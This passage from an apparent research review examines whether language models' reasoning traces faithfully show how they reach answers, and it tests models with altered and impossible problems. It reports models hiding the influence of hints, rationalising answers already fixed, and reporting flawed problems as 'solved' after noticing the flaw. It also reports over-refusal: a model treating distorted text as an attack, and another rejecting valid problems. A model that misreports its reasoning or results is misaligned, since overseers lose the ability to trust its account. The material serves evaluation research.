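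A high pass rate from a model grader, like the 91% in OncoRounds, is therefore weak evidence of sound reasoning. Before relying on a grader, a tester should check how many known errors it catches in solutions with right answers.

### What people can report about their own thinking

Even a perfect grader of steps could judge only the text. Psychologists have long debated whether what people say reflects how they think. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often can't observe the causes of their own judgements, so they offer explanations that sound plausible. In one experiment, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They strongly preferred the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that position had affected their choice.

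Nisbett and Wilson also discussed a problem that Norman Maier studied in 1931. People had to tie together two cords that hung from the ceiling too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to set one swinging like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually made a cord swing. Many then found the solution within a minute, but most didn't mention the hint when they explained how they thought of it.

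K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the accuracy of a report depends on what researchers ask for and when. People who say what is on their mind as they work report the contents of short-term memory, which they can do fairly accurately without much change to how they solve the problem. People who explain afterwards why they did something often have to guess. Ericsson and Simon accepted that even thinking aloud is incomplete, because well-practised steps can bypass short-term memory. That fits the Simons' physics expert, who often gave a result without mentioning the formula.

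A model writes its reasoning trace before giving the answer, so the trace is more like thinking aloud than explaining afterwards. The trace can also serve as working memory, since the model processes everything it has written so far to produce each new token. But the model doesn't necessarily use the trace this way.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) separates three properties that a faithful trace should have:

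- **Sufficiency:** the trace determines the answer.
- **Completeness:** the trace includes everything in the prompt that affected the answer.
- **Necessity:** the model gets its answer through the trace, not straight from the prompt.

A trace can have one of these properties without the others. The expert-like trace for the braking car is sufficient, because anyone who follows it will reach 48 m, but it isn't necessary if the model would have answered 48 m without it.

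### Cues that the trace leaves out

To test completeness, researchers usually plant a cue, as Maier did, and check whether the trace mentions it. *CRoS* (2026) uses a fairly strict version. The researchers select questions that the model answers correctly, add a hint that suggests a wrong answer, and look at the cases where the model switches to that answer:

acknowledgement rate = switches where the trace admits the hint's influence ÷ all switches

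If 40 answers switch to the hinted answer and the model gives the hint as the reason in 10 of the traces, the rate is 25%. The hint very probably caused the switches, because the model answered these questions correctly without it and would be unlikely to reach the hinted answer to an open-ended question by luck.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews earlier tests of this kind. In one, researchers reordered answer options to favour a particular choice. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that choice and justified it at length, but never mentioned the order. Later reasoning models disclose such influences more often, but still unreliably. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which the rate at which these models acknowledged a hint was often below 20%.

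Correct hints are a bigger problem for a tester because they produce correct answers. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) collects cases where a model was wrong without a hint and right with one, but wrote a trace that never mentioned the hint. The reasoning in such a trace may still be sound, just as a student who looks up the answer at the back of the book may then work out a good derivation. But the trace would give a tester no sign that the model had needed help.

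Sometimes a rationalisation is easy to spot. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate a student who had given a particular wrong answer. In the student's problem, Julia buys a package of spoons, gets 5 more from her husband, uses 3 and has 12 left, so the package held 10. The student answered 4. Claude solved the equation correctly, got 10, and then subtracted 6 for no good reason. If it had introduced the error earlier and more smoothly, a reader might not have noticed that it was working towards a fixed answer.

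Models can be unfaithful even without planted hints, which are artificial. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes earlier research in which a model could answer "Yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" At least one of the two supporting arguments must be wrong. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compares traces in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question. These traces were almost as similar to each other as traces that led to the same answer, and mostly differed only in the final attribution. Only GPT-4o's reasoning clearly changed with its answer.

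In a physics problem, a model might choose conservation of energy because of a single cue, the word "frictionless", and then write that the principle applies because nothing dissipates energy. Stating when a principle applies was one of the better signs of expertise in people, but a model's statement could be a justification for a choice that the word had already triggered.

### Changing a step

To test whether an answer depends on the trace, Jia and Mu damage the trace and see what happens:

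1. Pick a question that the model answers correctly in at least three steps.
2. Change one step, for example by altering a number or asserting a wrong answer.
3. Delete everything after it.
4. Have the model continue from there, and compare the new answer with the original.

They ran this more than 21,000 times with Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, on three sets of questions.

| Questions | Usual accuracy | Followed the error to a wrong answer |
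|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

On the easy math, the model reached the right answer without mentioning the error 94.5% of the time. It depended on the written reasoning much more when the questions were hard for it. The two sets also had different types of changes, but that doesn't explain the pattern. When Jia and Mu altered only numbers, the model followed 3.9% of the errors on grade-school math and 64.5% on harder arithmetic.

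The figure for difficult reasoning is probably too high, because the scoring sometimes marked right answers as wrong. In a random sample that people checked, the model followed the error on 24% of difficult reasoning questions, 15% of knowledge questions and no grade-school math questions. The split between silently ignoring an error and openly correcting it is even less reliable, because the share of recoveries that the model grader labeled silent ranged from 4% to 89% depending on its instructions.

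If a model recovers from a damaged step, that doesn't prove the original step contributed nothing to the answer. The model has the question and can silently redo the calculation. Suppose a tester changes the stopping time in the expert-like braking trace from 5 seconds to 3. A model that relies on this number would conclude that the car has already stopped by 4 seconds. A model that didn't use its written analysis would still answer 48 m, but so would one that silently corrected the number. Changing the time to 7 seconds would reveal even less, because the car would still be moving at 4 seconds, so the formula would still apply.

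Larger models may be even more likely to override the written steps. Ikram and colleagues asked models to continue a student's flawed working without correcting it. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right answer 70% of the time and the student's answer 22%. A model this strong can solve a school problem without the written steps, so they are poor evidence of how it reached its answer.

### Answers that the model settles early

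Du and colleagues measured the influence of a step without changing it. They cut a trace after each step, had the model write 50 new endings and counted how many reached the original answer. In one geometry solution, the model wrote that it might have set up the problem incorrectly, which had no effect on the chance of reaching the original answer. Later it wrote that it might have misplaced point A. This raised the chance from about 52% to 94% because it had found a real mistake.

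In the solutions used to test graders, which came from a small Qwen model, only about 2% of steps changed this chance substantially. Model graders could barely identify these steps from the text. On correct solutions, even graders that Du and colleagues had specially trained reached only 10–20% of the best score that the noise in the data allowed. They reached roughly half of that best score on incorrect solutions.

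A step with no measurable influence can still be part of how a model solves a problem. If the model solves the problem reliably, it will do so again when restarted from any point in the trace, so every step looks unimportant even if the solution requires it. Du and colleagues found that 24% of Qwen's responses were likely to succeed from the first step with thinking mode off, compared with 61% with it on. They interpret this as problems being "effectively solved before the response begins". But each new ending includes fresh reasoning, so the model may instead solve these problems reliably once it starts to think.

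It is more plausible that a model settles on its answer early when it is given a hint. Du and colleagues gave a model 100 anecdotes and asked whether the writer of each was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of responses had at least one step that substantially changed the likely answer. With a hint that the writer was not in the wrong, only 15% did, and the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time. In most of the responses with a hint, therefore, the reasoning had little effect on the verdict.

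Du and colleagues also cite *Reasoning Theater* (2026), in which Siddharth Boppana and others found that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. This makes checking at the end of a trace especially hard for a tester to interpret, because it may be a real test of the answer or may have had no chance of changing it.

### Right answers without the work

Counting is a useful test of faithfulness because everyone knows what steps it should involve. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, gave 205 models strings of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas between, and asked how many there were. They defined a model's capacity as the length up to which it usually gives the exact number. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627.

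They then read reasoning traces from 117 model configurations. Of 80 correct answers beyond a model's capacity, 30 came with no executed count. One model with a capacity of 132 correctly answered 198, although it had stopped counting at 93 and then written "I'll settle on 198 as my count". In 434 of 697 traces with wrong answers, the answer couldn't be derived from the visible text.

Silent counting may not explain all 30 cases. Some providers release only a summary of the trace, which may leave out a count the model wrote. Other cases may be lucky guesses, since a model that estimates the length will sometimes get the exact number. But silent counting is plausible, because in six open models Dai and Fan could often read the running count from the internal states just before the model answered, at least for strings within the model's capacity.

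Written reasoning helps much more when the model can write down the information it needs. A model can't easily mark its place among identical items, and turning on reasoning didn't change the median capacity for counting them. In another task, models tracked objects through a series of swaps, each of which they could name and write down. Reasoning let 12 of 13 models handle longer series, and the median gain was more than fourfold.

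Together with the damaged-step experiments, this suggests that a trace is most informative when the model can't solve the problem without writing and can write down the intermediate results. Ordinary textbook exercises are close to the worst case because they are easy for current models, so the trace may reveal little about how the model got the answer.

### Plans that the model never writes down

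A model can also analyze a problem without writing the analysis down. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on artificial school math problems, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. The problems included quantities that the solver didn't need. In a simple example, X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and the task is to find Y. The shortest solution calculates X, then Y, and skips E.

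The models nearly always wrote the shortest solution, which is hard to do without identifying in advance which quantities matter. To check whether the models had done this, Ye and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a model's internal states. Using the states at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, a probe predicted whether the solution needed a given quantity with about 90% accuracy or more in every test.

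A probe can find information that a model never uses, but this model's mistakes suggest that it used the plan. In one test, its correct solutions included 332 unnecessary calculations. For 227 of these, the probe had classified the quantity as necessary before the model wrote its first step.

These models were tiny, and training taught them to plan without writing the plan down because their training solutions contained only necessary steps. Ye and colleagues don't claim that large models work the same way, but the experiment shows that a language model can choose what to calculate before it writes anything. A trace that goes straight to the equations may therefore come from plug-and-chug or from an unwritten plan, much as a human expert may recognise a principle without mentioning it.

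Both kinds of mismatch weaken a process signature. In the earlier invented case, the signature appeared in 90% of expert-like solutions and 20% of plug-and-chug ones, a likelihood ratio of 4.5. If half of the plug-and-chug solutions without the signature gain some decorative analysis, 60% of plug-and-chug solutions will show it. If some expert-like solutions also leave their analysis unwritten, so that only 70% show the signature, the ratio falls to 70 ÷ 60, or about 1.17. When 70% of correct solutions are expert-like, seeing the signature then raises the chance that a correct solution is expert-like to only 73%, compared with 91% before. Not seeing it lowers the chance to 64%, compared with 23% before.

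### Why tool calls are firmer evidence

Tool calls avoid some of these problems because another program does the work and records it. If a model uses a program to count the items in a list, the counting actually happens. A tool can also return something the model couldn't have known beforehand, such as the resistance between two terminals of a hidden circuit. If the model's answer depends on that reading, the model can't have chosen its answer before making the call.

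But a log can't show why the model made a call or whether the result affected its answer. A model could use a calculator to find that the braking car stops after 5 seconds, then put 4 seconds into the formula without comparing the two. The call would have no effect on the answer, like a sentence of written reasoning that the model didn't use.

A model can also pass the wrong data to a working tool. Dai and Fan asked two models only to copy a string of identical items into a tool call, not to count them. One copied exactly up to 420 items, then began to leave out blocks of 50 to 200. The other copied exactly up to 448 items, then began to repeat items, making its copy up to 475 items too long. A program that counted these copies would count them correctly but give the wrong total for the original string, and the log would look like careful work. Dai and Fan suggest having the tool read the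 stored original instead of the model's copy.

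## Altered and impossible problems as an independent check

A tester can't be sure from reasoning traces or tool logs how a model reached its answer. Without relying on either, the tester can change the problem so that the rote method no longer works, then check whether the model still gets it right.

### A board of negative length

This kind of test goes back at least to 1966, when Jeffery Paige and Herbert Simon gave people algebra word problems that described impossible situations. According to Chi and colleagues, a few people saw at once that something was wrong. Others wrote equations first and realised the problem was impossible only when the solution made no sense, such as a board with a negative length.

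Here is an invented problem of the same kind. Someone saws a board in two. One piece is three-quarters as long as the whole board, and the other is 2 feet longer than that piece. How long was the board? If x is its length in feet,

¾x + (¾x + 2) = x

so x = −4. The algebra is right, but anyone who pictures the board knows that once three-quarters of it is gone, the other piece must be the shorter one.

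A solver who answers −4 probably hasn't thought about the board at all. One who rejects the problem may have pictured the board from the start or only noticed that the answer was negative, and the reply alone may not show which. A negative length is easy to spot, so a stricter test needs a problem where the formula gives a believable wrong answer, as it does for the braking car at 6 seconds.

### What each change isolates

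In a well-known problem from the GSM8K benchmark, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each, so she makes (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18 a day. The altered versions below are invented.

| Change | New version | Right answer | Likely rote answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different number | The ducks lay 32 eggs | $50 | $50 |
| Irrelevant data | Five of the eggs she sells are small | $18 | $8, from subtracting the five |
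| Altered premise | She sells eggs only in pairs, at $2 a pair | $8 | $18 |
| Missing premise | The problem gives no price | Not enough information | A figure based on an invented price |
| Contradictory premise | The ducks lay 5 eggs | Impossible | −$4 |

Changing a number mainly exposes memorised answers, not plug-and-chug. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 study that turned problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, into templates with variable numbers. Models' accuracy fell by 58–80% relative to the original problems. *MATH-Perturb* tested mostly newer models and found much smaller drops after simple changes, and OpenAI's o1-mini rose from 94% to 95%.

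One older model, MetaMath-13B, shows what memorisation looks like. It solved 32% of the original problems that came from MATH's public training set, but only 7% after simple changes. On problems from the test set, its score rose from 5% to 8% after the same kind of changes. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) uses a similar test with puzzles about liars and truth-tellers. It changes what one character says so that the answer is different, but solving the puzzle still takes the same principle and about the same effort.

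Irrelevant data can expose a solver that uses every number it gets, like the Dublin student who listed the watermelon's mass, but the effect may not show up in accuracy. *Social-R1* (2026) added irrelevant details to 40 questions about social situations that two models had answered correctly. The models' accuracy barely changed, but DeepSeek-R1 wrote much longer traces. A version of the other model that had been rewarded only for right answers in training handled the distractions worst.

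### Changing the premise

The most direct test of plug-and-chug is to change a problem's premise so that the old method no longer applies, because a model can still carry out that method. Huang and colleagues had 12 PhD students write two new versions of each of 279 hard MATH problems. Both versions changed the text only slightly, but the original method still worked on the "simple" version and no longer worked on the "hard" one.

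In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random. The chance that their seats are consecutive is 10/120, or 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the first and third must each sit next to the second. Of the 720 ordered choices, 20 work, so the chance is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the order mattered but still reduced the condition to "all three sit together" and answered 1/12. It was right in half of its 20 attempts.

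| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94% | 95% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92% | 91% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 62% | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65% | 58% | 39% |

All of these models are old now. Part of the drop also comes from added difficulty, because many of the hard versions have polynomials of higher degree or numbers too large for brute force. To separate this from plug-and-chug, Huang and colleagues read 20 of each model's errors on hard versions of problems it had otherwise solved. They attributed about eight of o1-mini's errors (40%) and five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25%) to reusing a memorised method or assumption. The samples are small, but they suggest that most of the failures weren't plug-and-chug.

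Accuracy can also drop for reasons unrelated to method. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) distorts the text of competition problems in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. Two open models lost about half their accuracy. Closed models mostly kept theirs, except Claude Opus 4.6, which lost 52%, apparently because it misclassified the distorted text as an attack and refused to answer. A tester who saw only the score might have concluded that the model couldn't reason about an unfamiliar problem.

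### Missing and contradictory premises

Removing a premise tests whether the solver notices that its method needs information the problem doesn't provide. GPT-4 rarely handled such problems well in 2023. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) found a different difficulty in reasoning models, which often noticed the gap early but didn't commit to that judgement. They reread the question, guessed what the user meant and wrote two to four times as much as usual. Models without a reasoning mode wrote less and pointed out the gap sooner.

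Contradictions are easy to produce in bulk. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) has a model insert them into problems it can already solve, for instance by adding a condition that conflicts with the others. Confirming that the altered problems are really impossible is harder, so the researchers checked their final test set by hand.

Models may also call a problem impossible for the wrong reason. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), some models were much more likely to claim that large problems had no solution, apparently because they had given up on the computation. A tester therefore also needs to know how often a model rejects solvable problems.

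### Thirty pairs of engineering problems

The best recent test of this kind is in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026), which gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair has a valid version and a flawed one, in which a single changed value or assumption makes the situation physically impossible. In some flawed versions, a beam carries more than its collapse load, or a turbine disk spins faster than its bursting speed.

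Two independent numerical methods had to agree on every answer to within one part in a million. A separate engineering simulator checked three of the five problem types and confirmed every flaw in them. These checks matter because a good solver would be penalised if a "flawed" problem actually had a solution.

One pair concerns a beam lying on a bed that can push up on it but can't hold it down. A heavy load near the right end tips the beam, so its left end rises 3.49 mm. In the valid version, a gauge at the left end shows this rise. In the flawed version the gauge shows the end 2.84 mm *lower*, which contradicts the rest of the data. Four models dealt with the flawed version in four ways:

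- GPT-6-Astra reported that it couldn't solve the problem and explained the contradiction.
- Claude Fable 5.1 pointed out that the gauge was inconsistent, ignored it, solved the rest and reported the problem as solved.
- Claude Sonnet 5 took the gauge as confirmation that the left end had stayed down.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 simply built its answer on the gauge reading.

Haiku's answer is the closest to plug-and-chug, since it put a given number where it seemed to fit. Sonnet 5 considered whether the end would lift but got it wrong.

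Every reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and the main prompt didn't warn that a problem might be flawed. Yang and Wang counted a reply as a rejection if its status was "cannot solve" or it omitted a required answer. They measured solving ability on 25 other valid problems of the same types.

| Model | Valid problems solved (of 25) | Flawed versions rejected (of 30) | Valid versions rejected (of 30) |
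|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 25 | 30 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24 | 28 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 23 | 30 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 23 | 27 | 0 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 23 | 29 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 22 | 30 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17 | 20 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 28 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 22 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 3 | 0 |
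| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 10 | 14 |

Models that solved more valid problems generally rejected more flawed ones (rank correlation 0.70). But GPT-5.5 solved 16 valid problems and rejected 28 flawed ones, while Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected only 7. A tester who counted only solved problems would have wrongly ranked Opus 4.8 above GPT-5.5 at spotting flaws.

The last column is just as important. The open model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 flawed problems, more than Opus 4.8, but it also rejected 14 valid ones. Each time it cited only the difficulty of computing by hand, so none of its rejections is evidence that it checked the problem. The other models named the planted flaw in 275 of their 279 rejections.

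Some models may have missed a flaw because the problem was too hard for them. The valid version of each pair controls for this. Opus 4.8 solved the valid version of 25 pairs but rejected the flawed version in only 5 of them. Sonnet 5.5 solved the valid version of 28 pairs and rejected the flawed version in 26 of them. The control is weaker for the beam on the bed, because the gauge reading in most of its valid versions reveals one of the answers.

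### Noticing a flaw and still reporting "solved"

Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of 90 flawed problems, though all 12 replies stated the flaw. In 11 of them, the model answered a corrected version of the problem and still reported the original as solved. The other reply, from Opus 5, gave a number that doesn't fit any possible state of the beam in the problem.

These 12 failures are errors in reporting, not plug-and-chug. Eight of them involved the gauge. To notice that the gauge is wrong, a model has to work out what the beam does, and it is natural for an engineer to ignore an instrument that contradicts everything else. In five of the 11 corrected answers, the correction appeared only in the prose, so a program that read just the structured answer would have recorded a solved problem with numerical results.

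In *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026), a grader labels replies to unsolvable problems by the solver's final position. This would also group these 11 with the replies in which the solver never noticed a flaw. That makes sense for software that acts on the answer, but a tester looking for plug-and-chug should record separately whether the solver names the flaw.

Older models failed in other ways. On 14 of the 30 flawed problems, Sonnet 5 ran a check that should have exposed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Haiku 4.5 showed no check on 21 of the problems. Opus 4.8 failed on 23. It stated the flaw in 8 of these, drew the wrong conclusion from a check in 6 and showed no check in 9. In 5 of the 8 where it stated the flaw, it still calculated results for the impossible situation, such as the stresses left in a beam after a load it couldn't have survived. Two models assigned these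 labels and agreed well (kappa 0.89), but no human expert has checked them.

Yang and Wang also tested 20 pairs of more standard, single-topic problems. The strongest models were worse at rejecting these than the harder set, although they found ordinary problems of this kind easy. GPT-6-Astra rejected 16, Fable 5.1 rejected 14 and Opus 5 only 8. Among the seven best solvers, 25 of the 43 failures on the standard set showed no check, compared with none of the 13 on the harder set. The two sets had different types of flaws, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, it would be natural for a model to check less when a problem looks routine, and plug-and-chug usually works on routine problems.

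Models are often able to check for errors. When Yang and Wang asked Opus 4.8 to look for mistakes in worked solutions to standard problems, it found all 21 planted errors and raised no false alarms. When it wasn't asked to check, it rejected only 6 of the 20 flawed problems. It seems to have missed the rest more because it didn't habitually check than because it couldn't, much like the Maryland students who failed to use knowledge they had.

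### How the answer options change the result

Yang and Wang later retested four models with a different answer format. They replaced the option "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason, but didn't tell the models to check anything. Each cell gives the result with the original format, then with the new one.

| Model | Pairs | Flawed versions rejected | Valid versions solved | Both |
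|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30 | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 12 → 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30 | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 8 → 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 26 → 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16 | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 7 |

The new format significantly increased the rejection rate for flawed problems in every model except Sonnet 5.5, whose rate was already near the maximum. But three models also solved fewer valid problems. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 each rejected two valid problems that they hadn't rejected before. Sonnet 5's figures are the least reliable because a usage limit cut its run short, leaving six of its 16 replies to flawed problems in the original format missing.

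Part of the gain probably comes from giving models a suitable way to report what they had already noticed. But Opus 4.8 hadn't mentioned the flaw in most of its earlier failures, and with the new format it rejected every flawed problem, so the option may also have prompted it to check. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* found the reverse effect when the prompt stopped offering a way to answer that no solution existed. Most models then detected far fewer impossible problems, though GPT-5.2 was less affected.

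A test format that mentions flaws therefore measures whether a model *can* check for them. Leaving out the mention brings the test closer to measuring whether the model checks unprompted. Wieman and Price's tests for students separate prompted from unprompted decisions for a similar reason.

A single run can also mislead. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 flawed problems in its first three runs, but only 12 about a day later with the same prompt, and its apparent lead over Opus 4.8 almost disappeared. Yang and Wang couldn't tell whether the company had changed the model or its behaviour just varies that much.

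### Using pairs to test a process signature

A tester can use paired problems to validate a process signature independently, because success on the altered version shows that the model wasn't just applying a rote method.

A right answer to the valid version can be a very poor predictor of whether a model will reject the flawed one. In Yang and Wang's first set of runs, models that had solved the valid version rejected the flawed one at very different rates: 93% for Sonnet 5.5, 76% for Opus 5, 20% for Opus 4.8 and 6% for Sonnet 5. A good signature could therefore predict rejection much better than the answer does.

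A validation study could work like this:

1. Build pairs in which a rote method solves the valid version and fails on the altered one, and confirm this by running a simple script that uses the method.
2. Give a model both versions in separate sessions, several times each.
3. Keep the solutions that got the valid version right. Score each for the signature, without knowing how the model did on the altered version.
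4. Predict success on the altered version from what a tester knows without reading the solution, such as which model it was, the type of problem and how often the model solves the valid version.
5. Add the signature to the prediction, and see whether it improves on types of problem that the tester hasn't used before.

The fourth step makes the comparison fair, because a model that gets the valid version right more often probably also does better on the altered one. A signature is useful only if it helps predict performance on the altered version beyond what accuracy on the valid version already predicts.

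Suppose a tester scores Opus 4.8's 25 correct solutions. For 5 of them, the model also rejected the flawed version of the problem. The signature counts here are invented.

| | Signature A | Signature B |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions that show it | 8 | 20 |
| Of these, flawed version rejected | 4 | 4 |
| Chance of rejection with the signature | 50% | 20% |
| Chance of rejection without it | 6% | 20% |
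| Likelihood ratio | 4 | 1 |

Both signatures appear in four of the five successes, so a tester who looked only at successes would rate them equally. But signature B is just as common among the failures, so it doesn't help tell the two apart. Signature A looks excellent, but the sample is small. If A had no value, a result this strong would occur by chance about 2% of the time. If three of the eight solutions showing A had been successes instead of four, that figure would be 17%. A reliable study would need hundreds of pairs.

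Some of the altered problems should be solvable, because a habit of looking for contradictions would help a model reject impossible problems but not choose the right method when a premise changes. The two versions should also be about equally hard, or the signature may just predict which solver is better at hard problems.

Yang and Wang's pairs don't quite fit the first step. They accepted a problem for the harder set only if each of the main textbook shortcuts gave at least one answer that was off by more than 10%, even in the valid version. A model that solved the valid version therefore wasn't relying on those shortcuts. When Opus 4.8 missed the flaw in the flawed version, it had often shown that it could analyse the situation but hadn't compared its analysis with everything in the problem. Experts make that comparison, but it is only part of the difference between expert-like solving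 and plug-and-chug.

### Studies that come close

No published study seems to have done all of this. *Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) probably comes closest in method. It turns a model's written solution into a small program, changes a number in the question, and compares the program's result with the model's own answer to the new question. In one solution to the problem about Janet's ducks, LLaMA-2-7B multiplied the 16 eggs by the 3 she eats and ended up with 41 eggs to sell at $2 each, for $82. If the price rises to $5, the same steps give $205, but the model answered $450.

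Of the solutions that passed this test, 61% were correct, compared with 32% of all the solutions tested. But the test failed 45.5% of the correct solutions, and LLaMA-2-7B is very weak by current standards. More importantly, the test checks for consistency, so a plug-and-chug solver that always uses the same formula would pass. The test could even fail a solver that understands the problem. For example, a solver might use the standard formula for the braking car at 4 seconds and then correctly answer 50 m at 10 seconds. It would fail because applying its earlier steps at 10 seconds gives 0 m.

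Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, compared a process measure with performance on altered problems. They scored traces for contradictions between neighbouring sentences, then reworded the problems each model had solved and checked whether it still got them right. Across seven models and four benchmarks, the two scores were not significantly correlated. This is a reason for caution about using coherence as a signature, but a rote method can still solve a reworded problem. The comparison also used averages for each model and benchmark, which can hide a relationship between the two scores across individual solutions.

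Other work connects reasoning quality with something beyond the original answer. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to grade the traces in which small open models were most confident. Two models that each solved 63.6% of a set of math problems differed by 16.5 points out of 100 on this score, and models with higher scores tended to do better on other benchmarks. General ability could explain that correlation, and the grader saw the correct answers. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that altering prompts lowered a model grader's ratings of the reasoning by about 2 points out of 100. This measures how a change affects the trace, but not whether the original trace could have predicted the model's success.

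A first attempt at the full study could take fairly little work, because Yang and Wang plan to release every reply with its grade. Another researcher could score the correct replies to valid problems for early analysis, or for stating when a formula applies, and see which scores predict that the model rejects the flawed version. The replies may leave out much of the models' reasoning, though, so if a signature didn't predict rejection, the researcher couldn't tell whether it was a poor indicator or was just missing from the replies.

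## Whether the signatures mean the same in models as in people

Until someone runs such a study, the case for judging models by signs of human expertise rests on an analogy with three premises:

1. Experts show the pattern more often than beginners.
2. They do so because of how they organise their knowledge.
3. A model that shows the pattern has knowledge with a structure that does the same job.

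If all three hold, the pattern in a model's trace is some evidence that the model solved the problem in an expert-like way. The model wouldn't have to store physics as a person does, but it would have to use its knowledge to get from the situation to the right principle.

### What the patterns reveal in people

Whether experts show a pattern more often than novices depends on the pattern. The evidence is strongest for recognising the underlying principle. In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre asked people which mechanics problems would have similar solutions. Experts relied mainly on the principle, though problems that looked alike still misled them. Repeats of the sorting task haven't always found a clear gap between students and more advanced physicists, and the result seems to depend heavily on which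 problems are used.

Other patterns are less dependable. Good students also did qualitative analysis, and the Simons' expert commented on his own work less than the novice did. Fully trained doctors needed fewer findings than residents, but in OncoRounds, models that obtained more of the data tended to score higher.

Psychologists usually explain the sorting results by how people store what they know. Mestre, Dufresne and colleagues (1988) write in *Hierarchical Problem Solving as a Means of Promoting Expertise* that experts keep information in hierarchical clusters linked by principles. Novices' knowledge has fewer connections, so they start from the objects in a problem and look for equations. *Role of Analogical Reasoning in the Induction of Problem Categories* tentatively gives much the same explanation. Mestre and colleagues also cite some causal evidence from two 1984 studies, in which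 teaching physics in a hierarchical form improved students' problem solving and recall.

This explanation doesn't cover every pattern. The Simons' program chose equations in the same order as an expert just by matching symbols, so using that order is poor evidence of well-organised knowledge, even in a person.

The effort of analysing a problem may also be part of the explanation. People have limited time and working memory, and analysis is hard for someone who doesn't know the subject well. Mestre and colleagues gave students a program that led them through an analysis one menu at a time. All of the students had earned at least a B in mechanics, but they completed an appropriate analysis on fewer than half of the problems. A student's good unprompted analysis is informative partly because a weaker student would struggle to produce one.

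Writing a paragraph of analysis takes a model little compute, and its training data includes many worked solutions that open with one. Nwadike and colleagues compare a model that has seen three problems of some type with one that has seen 10,000. The first may have to reason through the next problem, while the second may just complete a familiar pattern. That pattern could include an opening analysis, so the third premise needs its own evidence.

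### One score, two meanings

*Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) compares giving human tests to AI models with strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but nobody would take a zero to mean that the robot is dead.

They argue that anyone comparing people with models needs measurement invariance, the condition that a score indicates the same underlying trait in both groups. Formally, it requires

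P(score, given skill and group) = P(score, given skill)

If a person and a model are equally skilled, their expected scores should be the same.

A simple version assumes that scores rise in a straight line with skill, apart from random noise:

score = starting level + slope × skill

Suppose a tester scores early analysis from 0 to 100 and somehow knows each solver's true skill on a scale from 0 to 10.

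| True skill | A person's score (10 + 6 × skill) | A model's score (52 + 2 × skill) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28 | 58 |
| 8 | 58 | 68 |

A score of 58 indicates a skilled person but a weak model. Models have a high baseline score because they write some analysis whether or not they understand the problem.

The score also rises less with skill in models than in people, so changes unrelated to skill distort the skill estimate more. If rewording the prompt adds 6 points to the score, that looks like one extra point of skill in a person but three in a model. If only the starting levels differed, a 12-point gap between two solvers would mean the same difference in skill in both groups.

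Similar average scores don't establish invariance. Sühr and colleagues give the example of personality questionnaires, which score answers from 1 to 5 and reverse the scale for some statements. A model that answers 4 to everything gets 4 on the ordinary statements and 2 on the reversed ones. With equal numbers of each, its average is 3, which is close to many human averages.

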